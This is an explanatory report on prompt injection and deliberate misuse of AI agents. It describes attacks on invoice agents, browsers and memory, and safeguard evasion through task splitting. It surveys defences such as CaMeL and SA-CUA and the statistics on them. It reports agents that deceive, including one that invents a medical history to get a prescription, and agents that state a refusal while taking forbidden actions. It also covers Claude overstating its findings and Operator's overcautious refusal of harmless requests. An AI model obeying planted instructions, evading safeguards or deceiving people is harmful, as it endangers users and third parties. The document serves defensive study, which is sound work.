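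The University of Washington's study of data theft between websites, which included the attack on ChatGPT Atlas, covered seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that four were vulnerable. For users of those four, the same-origin policy holds only as long as the agent resists injections.

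In June, the security firm LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their guardrails and leak credentials, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome and an agent's memory, the notes it keeps for later sessions. A malicious instruction saved there is especially worrying for an agent that runs every morning, because one successful injection could affect every later run.

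These demonstrations show that real products had exploitable weaknesses. They don't show how often attacks succeed, because researchers publish their successes and seldom count their failures. They also don't measure how often criminals try. All of them predate the releases of Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so they don't contradict those models' better scores.

### Is the problem nearly solved?

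After Anthropic published the results for Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted that no attack had succeeded in 129 scenarios. Some evidence supports this optimism. Attack success rates have fallen by a factor of ten or more on several tests within a year, and different companies report the same trend. The tests are also harsh in one respect, because the attacker can often rehearse on the same scenarios used for scoring and has up to 200 attempts at each. A fraudster who emails a company doesn't know which model, instructions or safeguards it uses, and repeated attempts may attract attention.

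The zero applies only to Anthropic's own product, Claude Cowork, with auto mode on, as The Decoder also points out. A developer who builds an agent on the API gets the model and, with the official tools, the injection classifiers. Unless the developer adds a check on outgoing actions comparable to auto mode's, the figures without auto mode are the better guide.

Even for Cowork, 129 scenarios are a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all the situations an attacker could create, zero successful attacks would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of those situations. Attackers also look for weak situations and return to them rather than choosing at random.

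The attacks in the browser test may also have been out of date. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 says that testers developed the attacks for the revised set of 110 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.7, then applied them to newer models. Such a test measures whether old attacks still work, but it can't show what an attacker would find after a month of practice on the new model with auto mode on. Earlier cards included a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the latest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the zero figure.

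Coding tests show how much a better attacker can change the result. The Opus 5 card reports that the attacker, Shade, succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against that model. For the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan first repeated the test, then ran the same 40 scenarios with a new version of Shade that it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection classifiers |
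|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

Opus 5 resisted about 97% of the earlier attacker's attempts but only 9% of the new one's. With the classifiers on, the new attacker still broke all 40 scenarios at least once. Anthropic regards it as a stress test rather than a forecast of real attacks, because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used in the test. That is a fair objection to the size of the numbers, but the earlier attacker had the same advantage, and its low success rate had made the model look safe.

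When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, Anthropic's cyber classifier passes it to the older Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against misuse therefore weakened the protection against injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Some attacks on Opus 5 and Fable 5, by contrast, succeeded against those models directly.

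Anthropic has not reported testing the stronger attacker on graphical interfaces, so the 0.07% figure for Fable 5.1 there could hold up, or it could rise as the coding figures did. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Models have improved greatly since then, but they still take instructions and data in one sequence, so the reason for the concession remains.

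Even an attack with a very low success rate can be profitable in bulk. As Anthropic notes, sending the same email to a thousand inboxes takes no extra effort. Suppose a fraudster sends the doctored furniture bill to 10,000 companies, each using an invoice agent on which the attack works 0.07% of the time. About seven companies would pay, and the fraudster would collect 29,400 euros. Most fraudsters would succeed less often than Shade, which could rehearse its attacks, but one with an attack as good as the new version's might succeed far more often.

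## Defences against prompt injection

Some defences make an attack less likely to work, while others limit what a successful attack can do. The fraudster with 10,000 doctored furniture bills collected 29,400 euros because about seven invoice agents obeyed a hidden sentence. Better training or filtering that made the agents half as likely to obey would cut that to about 14,700 euros. If every company's harness could pay only into accounts already in the company's records, the fraudster would collect nothing, even if more of the agents obeyed.

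### Training and priority rules

Providers train their models to resist injections. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and earns rewards for the behaviour its trainers want. Claude works through simulated web pages and applications that contain planted instructions, and earns rewards for recognising the malicious ones and refusing to follow them. The training presumably must also reward finishing the user's task, because a model could otherwise learn to ignore everything it reads.

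A written warning in the prompt gives an agent only limited protection against prompt injection. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Instructions in the prompt alone lowered the attack success rate from 62% to 47%, compared with 23% for the final model.

Training also teaches models to rank instructions by where they come from. In OpenAI's models, a developer's message takes precedence over a user's. Developers can accidentally undo this protection by inserting untrusted text into their own messages. For example, the invoice agent's standing instructions might contain a blank that the harness fills in for each email, such as "You are processing a bill from [sender's name]". A fraudster could enter an instruction as the sender's name, and it would then carry the developer's authority. OpenAI therefore tells developers to put untrusted text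 in user messages instead, where it has less influence.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier can catch a prompt injection that the agent's training fails to stop. Operator's monitor is a useful example because OpenAI published both the attacks it caught and its false alarms.

The monitor caught 76 of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, a recall of 99%. The one it missed was borderline, and Operator itself didn't fall for it. With only 77 attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. New attacks may also evade the monitor more often than these did, as some had before OpenAI updated it.

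The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use. That is a low rate for one screen, but an agent looks at many:

```
false alarms per harmless screen   = 46 / 13,704 = 0.34%
P(at least one in 100 screens)     = 1 - (1 - 0.00336)^100 = 0.29
```

A harmless task of 100 screens would therefore have about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm if screens were independent. They probably aren't, because a supplier whose emails always contain a line like "forward this to your accounts department" might set off the monitor every time, while other suppliers never do. Fewer tasks would then have a false alarm, but some would have several. The average number of false alarms would stay the same, so an invoice agent that looks at 100 screens each morning would set off about 84 in 250 working days.

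How many alarms are real depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one screen in 100,000 is hostile, and the agents built by many developers look at ten million screens:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile screens | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless screens | about 33,600 | about 9,966,300 | 9,999,900 |

Only about one in 340 of the monitor's alarms is real. OpenAI reported that nine alarms in ten were real (a precision of 90%), but attacks were common in the test set. About one screen in 300 would have to contain an attack for even half of the alarms to be real.

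The assumed rate of one in 100,000 is plausible for the open web. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one in 78,000. The rate could be much higher in an accounts department's inbox, because fraudsters target it.

A classifier with a high share of false alarms can still be useful, but the false alarms limit what an alarm should trigger. If every alarm stops the work until a person looks, that person will see hundreds of harmless screens for every hostile one. A less disruptive response is better, such as the source check that Anthropic's classifiers trigger, or setting the flagged invoice aside and carrying on with the rest.

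### What adaptive attackers do to published defences

Developers can also add their own defences around the model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared several on the AgentDojo benchmark, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 41.7% | 71.7% |
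| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 85.5% |
| Injection detector | 8.0% | 41.5% |
| A second model that removes suspicious text from tool results | 0.0% | 74.1% |

The detector stopped most attacks but also halved the agent's useful work. The filter in the last row blocked every attack, and the agent still completed most tasks. A simple filter achieved similar results on several public benchmarks, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmarks' attacks are weak, rather than as evidence of a solution.

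Attackers succeed far more often when they know about the defence. Vaughan (2026) reports that adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences with success rates above 90%, although many had performed well against fixed lists of attacks. An attacker can study a published defence and keep rewording the attack until it works.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, has little faith in products that advertise catching 95% of attacks and calls that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security, where an attacker can keep looking for the remaining 5%. This argument is most convincing when attempts take little effort and one success does great harm. If the most an invoice agent can lose is a few thousand euros, stopping 95% of attacks is worthwhile, but it doesn't justify raising that limit.

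A check outside the model doesn't have this weakness in the same form. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of defence on agents that manage computer networks. The agents read tickets and logs in which attackers had planted false approvals for risky changes. Without a defence, three small open models took an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks. Safety instructions in the prompt reduced this to 25.6%, and a second model that judged each proposed action reduced it to 10.0%. A simple program that looked up the approval in the company's own records allowed no unsafe actions and still let every properly approved change through.

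Shayoni and colleagues assumed that attackers can't alter the approval records. An attacker can't get past the program by rewording a ticket, because the program doesn't read the ticket. They would have to break into the records instead, which is an older and better understood security problem.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can also limit an attack by not giving one agent every ability that the attack needs. For data theft, Willison lists three and calls the combination the *lethal trifecta*:

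- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

The invoice agent has all three. It reads the company's purchase orders and mail, it reads what strangers send, and its web searches send data outside the company. Connecting a single tool can give an agent all three. Willison's example is an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub. The server could read public comments from anyone, read private code, and publish changes containing that code. He adds that vendors can fix such leaks in their own products but can't protect people who combine tools themselves. Developers who build agents on an API routinely combine tools this way.

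The trifecta doesn't cover an attack that only redirects a payment, because no data has to leave. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Its three properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent should have at most two of them in one session. If it needs all three, it shouldn't work without supervision, which can be a person's approval or another reliable check. The invoice agent could give up any one of the three:

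| Property given up | What the invoice agent still does | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Processes bills from known suppliers only | Bills from new suppliers need a clerk, and a known supplier's hacked mailbox still gets through |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Reads bills and looks up suppliers on the web | The agent can't see purchase orders or the accounting software |
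| Changing things or communicating | Reads bills, compares them with orders and prepares payments | A person or a separate check has to release each payment |

The second option defeats the purpose of the agent, and the third is probably the best. An agent's set of properties can also change during a session. For instance, the invoice agent could look up the supplier on the web, and the harness could then permanently switch off web access before the agent opens the purchase orders. Anything hostile that the agent had read would still be in its memory, but it would no longer have a way to send the orders out.

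Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst outcomes, not every bad one. An agent that can only prepare payments can still prepare a false one, and a busy bookkeeper may release it. Meta concedes that some useful agents don't fit the rule, such as those that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

### Structured outputs

A developer can also split the work between two model calls and control what passes between them. With *structured outputs*, the first call can reply only in a fixed format. For the furniture bill, this might be:

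```
order_number:  7741
amount_eur:    4200
account:       (a bank account number)
```

An agent that handles email can split the work between two model calls. The first call reads the email and has no tools. The second has the tools but receives only three fields from the first, none of which can hold a sentence asking the agent to forward a competitor's prices. OpenAI recommends this design because injections often depend on free text passing from one step to the next, but warns that it doesn't remove the risk completely.

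The format limits what kind of value gets through, but a false value in the right format remains a risk. In the third field, for example, the white sentence can make the first call return the fraudster's account number, which has the same format as the real one. Even a yes-or-no field can do damage if a "yes" releases a payment.

### How CaMeL would handle the furniture bill

In 2023, Willison proposed a design with two models. A *privileged* model plans the work and never sees untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model reads the text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison acknowledges that if the quarantined model looks up an email address in some meeting notes, an attacker who has altered the notes can still choose the address. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, builds on Willison's design by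 adding a check on where each value came from (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025).

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice agent, the program might look like this:

```
for email in new_invoices():
    bill  = quarantined_model("Find the order number, amount and account", email)
    order = find_order(bill.order_number)
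    if bill.amount == order.amount:
        enter_payment(account=bill.account, amount=order.amount)
```

1. The bookkeeper asks for the new invoices to be processed. The privileged model sees this request and a description of the available tools, but no emails, and writes the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the fraudster's email and tags the text as coming from outside.
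3. The quarantined model reads the email, including the white sentence, and returns the fraudster's account number.
4. The interpreter tags the account number as outside data too, because it came from the email.
5. Before it enters the payment, the interpreter checks the company's policy, which allows payments only to accounts from the supplier records. This account came from an email, so the interpreter stops and can ask the bookkeeper.

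The program has no line that sends email, so nothing in the bill can make the agent forward a competitor's prices, however cleverly the attacker writes. This protection is called *control-flow integrity*. It does not prevent the second attack, in which the attacker corrupts a value in the program's existing payment line. Only the tags and the policy stop that, so a company that writes no policy for payments has no protection against it.

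Someone has to write those policies and keep them up to date. A strict policy on account numbers would also block every legitimate payment in this program, because `bill.account` always comes from an email. The program should look up the number in the supplier records instead. Willison, who calls CaMeL the first credible mitigation he has seen, worries about asking users to manage such rules. After two decades in security work, he still finds cloud permissions hard to get right.

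### What CaMeL costs

In its published results with GPT-4o, CaMeL blocked every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, it completed 53.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.0% for an agent without a defence. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which providers charge. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that use prompts or filters, because for each task it may have to write a program, rewrite it after errors, and make extra calls to the quarantined model.

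CaMeL did worse on ordinary tasks in an independent test. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code and found that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, although none of 629 attacks succeeded. The earlier test also found no successful attacks, but results on usefulness clearly depend on the setup.

Most of the lost tasks fail because the privileged model commits to a plan before it has seen any data. For example, if a supplier's bill covers only half of the chairs and refers to a second bill, an ordinary agent looks for the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that case.

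CaMeL lowers task success less with stronger models, which write better programs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on teams of agents that do industrial maintenance work. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL's guarantee when agents work in a team and pass tasks to each other in plain language. Suppose an invoice agent reads a bill, then pastes a summary into a message asking a separate mail agent to "send this summary to the warehouse". The mail agent treats the whole message as its user's request, including any hidden instruction that survived in the summary. Each agent follows CaMeL's rules, but the outside text has become a trusted instruction. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2,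 an attack of this kind sent job applicants' details to a stranger. The researchers closed the gap by passing outside data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read.

This reduced successful attacks in their benchmark from 0.2% to zero. GPT-5.5 also scored zero without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that as immunity, because a stronger adaptive attacker might still succeed. The same caution applies to CaMeL's zero scores. A better reason to consider CaMeL secure is that an attacker's text never reaches the model that plans, whatever attacks a benchmark contains. This protection requires the software to be correct, however, and researchers have found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter fails to track where a value came from.

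### Why a screen-driven agent fits badly

CaMeL assumes that the planner can work without seeing the data. An agent that uses a graphical interface normally chooses each click from the latest screenshot, which can contain hostile text. Hiding the screen from the planner would keep out that text, but the planner then couldn't locate the "Save" button or detect an error message. Policies are also harder to write for clicks than for function calls.

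*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for computer-using agents in which a planner writes the whole program before any model sees the screen. The program includes a branch for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model then looks at the screen, answers the queries written into the program and finds the buttons. These programs are long, averaging about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo programs. Roughly half of each program never runs.

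The defence worked better than one might expect, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 109 OSWorld tasks without the defence. With it, the agent completed 31 of them on the first attempt, and 62 at least once in five attempts. For payments, the first-attempt figure is the relevant one.

Attackers can still influence which of the program's planned branches runs, an attack Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. Almost every program includes a branch that closes cookie notices, so an attacker can draw a fake notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reports a cookie notice, the program runs that branch, and the click opens the attacker's website. The attack injects no instructions, and every step was in the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried to catch this by comparing the screenshot with the page's code and by asking a second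 model, but their attacks got past both checks.

### Hiding the untrusted parts of the screen

In October 2026, Seip and colleagues presented a less drastic solution called SA-CUA. Its planner sees the screen, but everything that outsiders could have written is covered up.

The system first hides the whole screen, then uncovers only what it has reason to trust, such as menus, toolbars and a website's own buttons. It chooses these using fixed rules based on the *accessibility tree*, the description of a screen's elements that programs for blind users rely on. A language model proposes the rules in advance from the page's structure with the text removed, so hostile text can't influence its proposals. The harness blocks any click or typing in a hidden area.

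Many tasks require information from those hidden areas. If a colleague's forum post recommends a software package, the agent has to get the package's name from the post. SA-CUA lets such a value through only after a check that Seip and colleagues call *endorsement*. A component without access to the value works out what it should be, using only trusted sources. Ordinary software then compares the two values.

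For the invoice agent, the quarantined model would read the account number on the furniture bill, and the software would compare it with the number in the supplier records. The planner could use the number only if the two matched. A fraudster could make this check fail and delay the payment, but couldn't get a false number through. A bill from a supplier that had changed banks would also fail the check until someone updated the records.

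Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an ordinary agent and with Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner:

| Test | Ordinary agent | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded: the agent could ignore the hostile text (42 tasks) | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded: the attack posed as part of the task (65 tasks) | 38.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
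| Attacks that succeeded: the attack replaced a value (78 tasks) | 38.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Completed under attack: the attack replaced a value | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| Completed with no attack: OSWorld (36 tasks) | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Completed with no attack: websites (99 tasks) | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

Attacks that replace a value are the most similar to invoice fraud. A typical attack is an email from an address that looks almost like a colleague's. SA-CUA completed more tasks under these attacks than the ordinary agent did, because an agent that accepts the false value also fails the task.

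SA-CUA completed about two thirds as many ordinary OSWorld tasks as the ordinary agent, and about half as many on the websites. Some of those tasks depend on information that nobody can verify independently, such as the condition of a used laptop, which only the seller's description mentions. On 160 hand-labelled screens, the rules hid all free text from outsiders, but when GPT-5.6 Luna proposed the rules, they also hid 61.8% of the trusted elements. Successful runs used 7.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent's, or 4.2 times when the provider could reuse stored parts of earlier requests.

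SA-CUA protects the agent's actions but does not stop it from putting a company's confidential information in a public post. The guarantee also depends on what people choose to trust. Seip and colleagues accepted GitHub as a reference for checking software names because many tasks would otherwise have been impossible, even though outsiders write much of what is on it.

Whether such a system is worth using depends partly on how well the best models resist attacks without it. Seip and colleagues tested ten of their hardest attacks on Anthropic's computer use tool with its classifiers on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a sales report to an impostor with a lookalike address. On these ten tasks, a company would have done better with Opus 5 alone than with a system that hides half the screen.

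But these were ten fixed attacks that nobody had adapted to Opus 5, and the stronger attacker in Gray Swan's coding tests did succeed against it. A company that relies on the model alone is assuming that no such attacker will target it. That may be reasonable for an agent that books meeting rooms, but it is much less reasonable for one that can empty a bank account.

The invoice agent can mostly avoid this choice, because only its last step needs a screen. A model without tools can turn each email into a few fixed fields. Ordinary code can match those fields with the purchase order and take the account number from the supplier records. The harness can then start a new session in which the computer-use model receives only the payment form and the values to type. The white sentence never reaches the model that clicks, unless the accounting software displays text from suppliers, such as a description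 copied from the bill. A general assistant that reads mail, shops and browses in one session has no such obvious place to divide the work.

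## Deliberate misuse by developers and users

Dividing the invoice agent's work into separate sessions protects the company from strangers who write to it, but not from a bookkeeper who uses the agent to pay a sham supplier. *Misuse* is harm that the person in charge of the agent intends, so better accuracy and resistance to injections don't prevent it.

### Malicious users and malicious developers

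When the developer is honest, a malicious user still has to work within the developer's harness. If a bookkeeper tries to steal by having the agent pay a sham supplier, the harness can require a colleague to approve every new supplier, and the logs can record who started each run. The model might also refuse, but refusal is probably the weakest barrier here, because a sham supplier's bill looks like any other bill.

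A malicious developer controls the harness, the standing instructions and the computer. Someone who builds an agent to send scam messages won't add an approval step or block any websites. The remaining barriers are the model's training, the provider's classifiers and the provider's power to close the account. With an open-weight model only the training remains, and the developer can retrain the model to stop refusing.

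### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot can write a scam message, but an agent can also open an account, find victims and send it. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do such work on real phones. They drew up 144 harmful tasks, including harassment, fake reviews and fraud, from regulations and published violation cases. They ran 50 of these in commercial apps, where a person checked every step and blocked the final harmful one, such as tapping "send".

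| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks refused | Average time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 96% | 0% | 89 seconds | Own hardware |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 86% | 14% | 320 seconds | $0.22 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 78% | 20% | 272 seconds | $0.04 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 78% | 0% | 58 seconds | Own hardware |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 6% | 76% | 204 seconds | $0.12 |

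A person needed 78 seconds per task on average. GUI-Owl is faster and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Running around the clock on one phone, it could attempt nearly 1,500 tasks a day and complete about 1,160 of them, compared with about 370 for a person in an eight-hour day. Apps would probably suspend many of the accounts well before it reached that total, but the test couldn't measure how soon because the reviewers blocked the final actions.

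Sun and colleagues based their definition of misuse on Chinese rules. About 12% of the original tasks concern "social polarization", which includes posts that oppose marriage or show off wealth. Many countries allow such posts, so a model that helps with them isn't necessarily unsafe. But these tasks don't explain the low refusal rates. In a larger test that recorded only the agent's first response, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks and 1.4% of fraud tasks.

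Harassment is easier to recognise than fraud because the insult or threat is in the instruction, whereas a fraud task may only ask the agent to send someone a message with a contact address. Some harm comes purely from repetition. One report against a rival shop is legitimate, but a thousand false ones could close it. An agent that handles a single report can't see the rest.

A malicious developer can split a harmful job into requests that each look innocent. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm working for Anthropic, tried this on Claude Fable 5.1 with tasks that required a working attack on a known software flaw. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers instead asked for separate pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explanations and small utilities. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, but only because a less capable second model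 supplied the crucial harmful steps.

The result took about 74 hours of work and more than 6,500 requests, so splitting the task into separate requests was slow and unreliable. It is still hard to prevent, because any rule that blocks those requests individually would also block honest programmers who need to make the same requests.

Agent software may do some of the splitting automatically, because agent frameworks often divide a task between models. Ding and colleagues found that these frameworks went ahead with about 95% or more of the test tasks in at least one of three runs, even when the underlying model had strong safety training. Claude models working alone went ahead with substantially fewer. The requests sounded harmless, though, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would handle openly criminal ones.

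### How often models refuse

In January 2025, OpenAI reported that Operator refused 97% of harmful agentic tasks, such as buying illicit goods. OpenAI had made Operator especially cautious, so it also refused about 45% of a standard set of harmless chat requests, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o. A refusal rate for harmful tasks is of little use without a matching figure for harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful tasks.

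Anthropic tests refusals in computer use with 112 tasks that involve surveillance, harmful content or abuse on a large scale. These are the results from its July and September 2026 system cards, without the extra safeguards that surround the models in use:

| Model | Harmful computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.8% |
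| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8% |

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 mainly by refusing to compile information on private individuals and to produce fraudulent documents. Newer models are not always stricter: Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, came out after Opus 5 but refused about nine fewer of the 112 tasks.

The computer-use test covers only harmful tasks, so it doesn't measure how often models refuse legitimate ones. Anthropic's test of Claude Code includes both kinds of request. In July, Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests and helped with 91.6% of legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests and helped with 99.8% of legitimate ones. Opus 5 strikes the better balance for most companies, because legitimate requests are presumably far more common than malicious ones.

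Refusals also depend on the developer's standing instructions. In Anthropic's tests of single harmful chat requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time on the API without instructions and 99.53% of the time with the instructions from Anthropic's own chat product. The failure rate was about eleven times as high without instructions. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failures discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Developers can close much of the gap by writing similar instructions, but malicious ones will leave them out.

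OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's actions as well as its final replies. It found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful requests and avoiding harmful actions, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives fraud and the planning of violent attacks as examples. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks meant to obtain help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's attack programs designed many of the test jailbreaks to get past earlier GPT models.

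Independent tests cover older models. Two benchmarks from 2025, CUAHarm and OS-Harm, found that leading models of the time carried out many harmful computer tasks when asked directly. The phone study is more recent, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since. It showed that a test that stops at the first response can miss many refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 37.9% of tasks at the first step and 76% when it worked through them on a phone. The two figures come from different numbers of tasks, but Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in other commercial models. However, an agent that refuses at the eighth step may already have gathered a victim's personal details.

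### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Providers have long trained models to refuse harmful requests in text and tested whether they do, but an agent can write a refusal and still carry out the harmful action. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an early example in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

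Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools in fields such as finance and medicine. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules but also requested the protected patient data and a document export. All six models sometimes combined a refusal with a forbidden action. Even when the standing instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 runs, or roughly one in twenty.

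The researchers judged the text by the final reply, after all the tool calls. A model could therefore look up the records and then decline to reveal them. The failure is limited if nobody sees the records, but declining after making a payment doesn't return the money.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matched requests, once in chat and once with tools available, and counted how often the requests that models refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls.

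| Model | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|
| Command R7B | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% |
| Qwen3 14B | 52% |

Command R7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure doesn't show good judgement. Safety reminders in the standing instructions helped some models much more than others. Compared with neutral instructions, they cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen and from 25% to 23% for Mistral.

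To find out why, Gupta and colleagues looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in chat and is linked to refusal. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by making the model stop using tools. The weakened pattern is therefore only part of the explanation.

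In the phone study, GUI-Owl similarly identified 68.8% of the harmful instructions when researchers asked it to judge them, but refused none when given them as tasks. An honest developer could therefore have a model judge each request before the agent starts. This would catch some openly harmful requests, but Sun and colleagues found that simple defences did little against less obvious misuse, such as coordinated fake reviews.

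Blocking forbidden actions in the harness is more dependable. When Cartagena and Teixeira did this, all six models leaked less private information, but they attempted forbidden actions just as often, so the block has to stay in place. It protects only against malicious users, since a malicious developer would remove it.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies have already used agents. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demanded money to keep it private. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services.

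In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers broke into a small number of them. They gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told it the work was defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes overstated its findings, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people still had to check the results.

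Both cases involved Claude Code, whose harness Anthropic wrote. A provider's own harness therefore doesn't guarantee protection from a determined user. The attackers mainly used code and commands, so the cases are better evidence about agents in general than about agents that click through screens.

In a test of screen-based misuse, the phone study's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to buy an ingredient for a highly toxic substance. The ingredient was available only in a prescription medicine. The agent invented a medical history, persuaded an online doctor to write a prescription, and ordered and paid for the medicine. Sun and colleagues believe this is the first documented case of an AI agent obtaining such a controlled material. A single purchase does not show how often the agent would succeed.

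It is hard to estimate from providers' reports how common misuse is, because providers can report only the cases they notice and they choose which ones to publish. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer won't appear in any provider's report.

### Provider controls and their costs

Providers can restrict who gets access. For its March 2025 preview of computer use, OpenAI chose developers from usage tiers 3 to 5, which developers reach largely by spending more on the API. This makes throwaway accounts more expensive and keeps new customers away from a risky tool. But it also shuts out students and small charities, while a profitable fraud ring can afford the spending.

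Identity checks make it harder for a banned developer to return under another name. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some advanced models, and said one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Honest developers may lack an accepted document or not want to hand one over. A criminal can use someone else's identity, or steal an API key from a developer who has already passed the check.

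Banning an account does little harm to honest developers if the provider identifies the right person, but keeping that person out is difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities for their own models. Most fraudsters don't have the resources of an AI company, but the case shows that bans alone can't keep out a well-funded group.

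A provider can also restrict accounts without banning them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts that it considers higher risk, and its monitoring uses more context for those users. The added context could help detect harmful tasks split across several conversations. Most honest developers won't notice these measures, but security researchers may, because their ordinary work resembles an attacker's.

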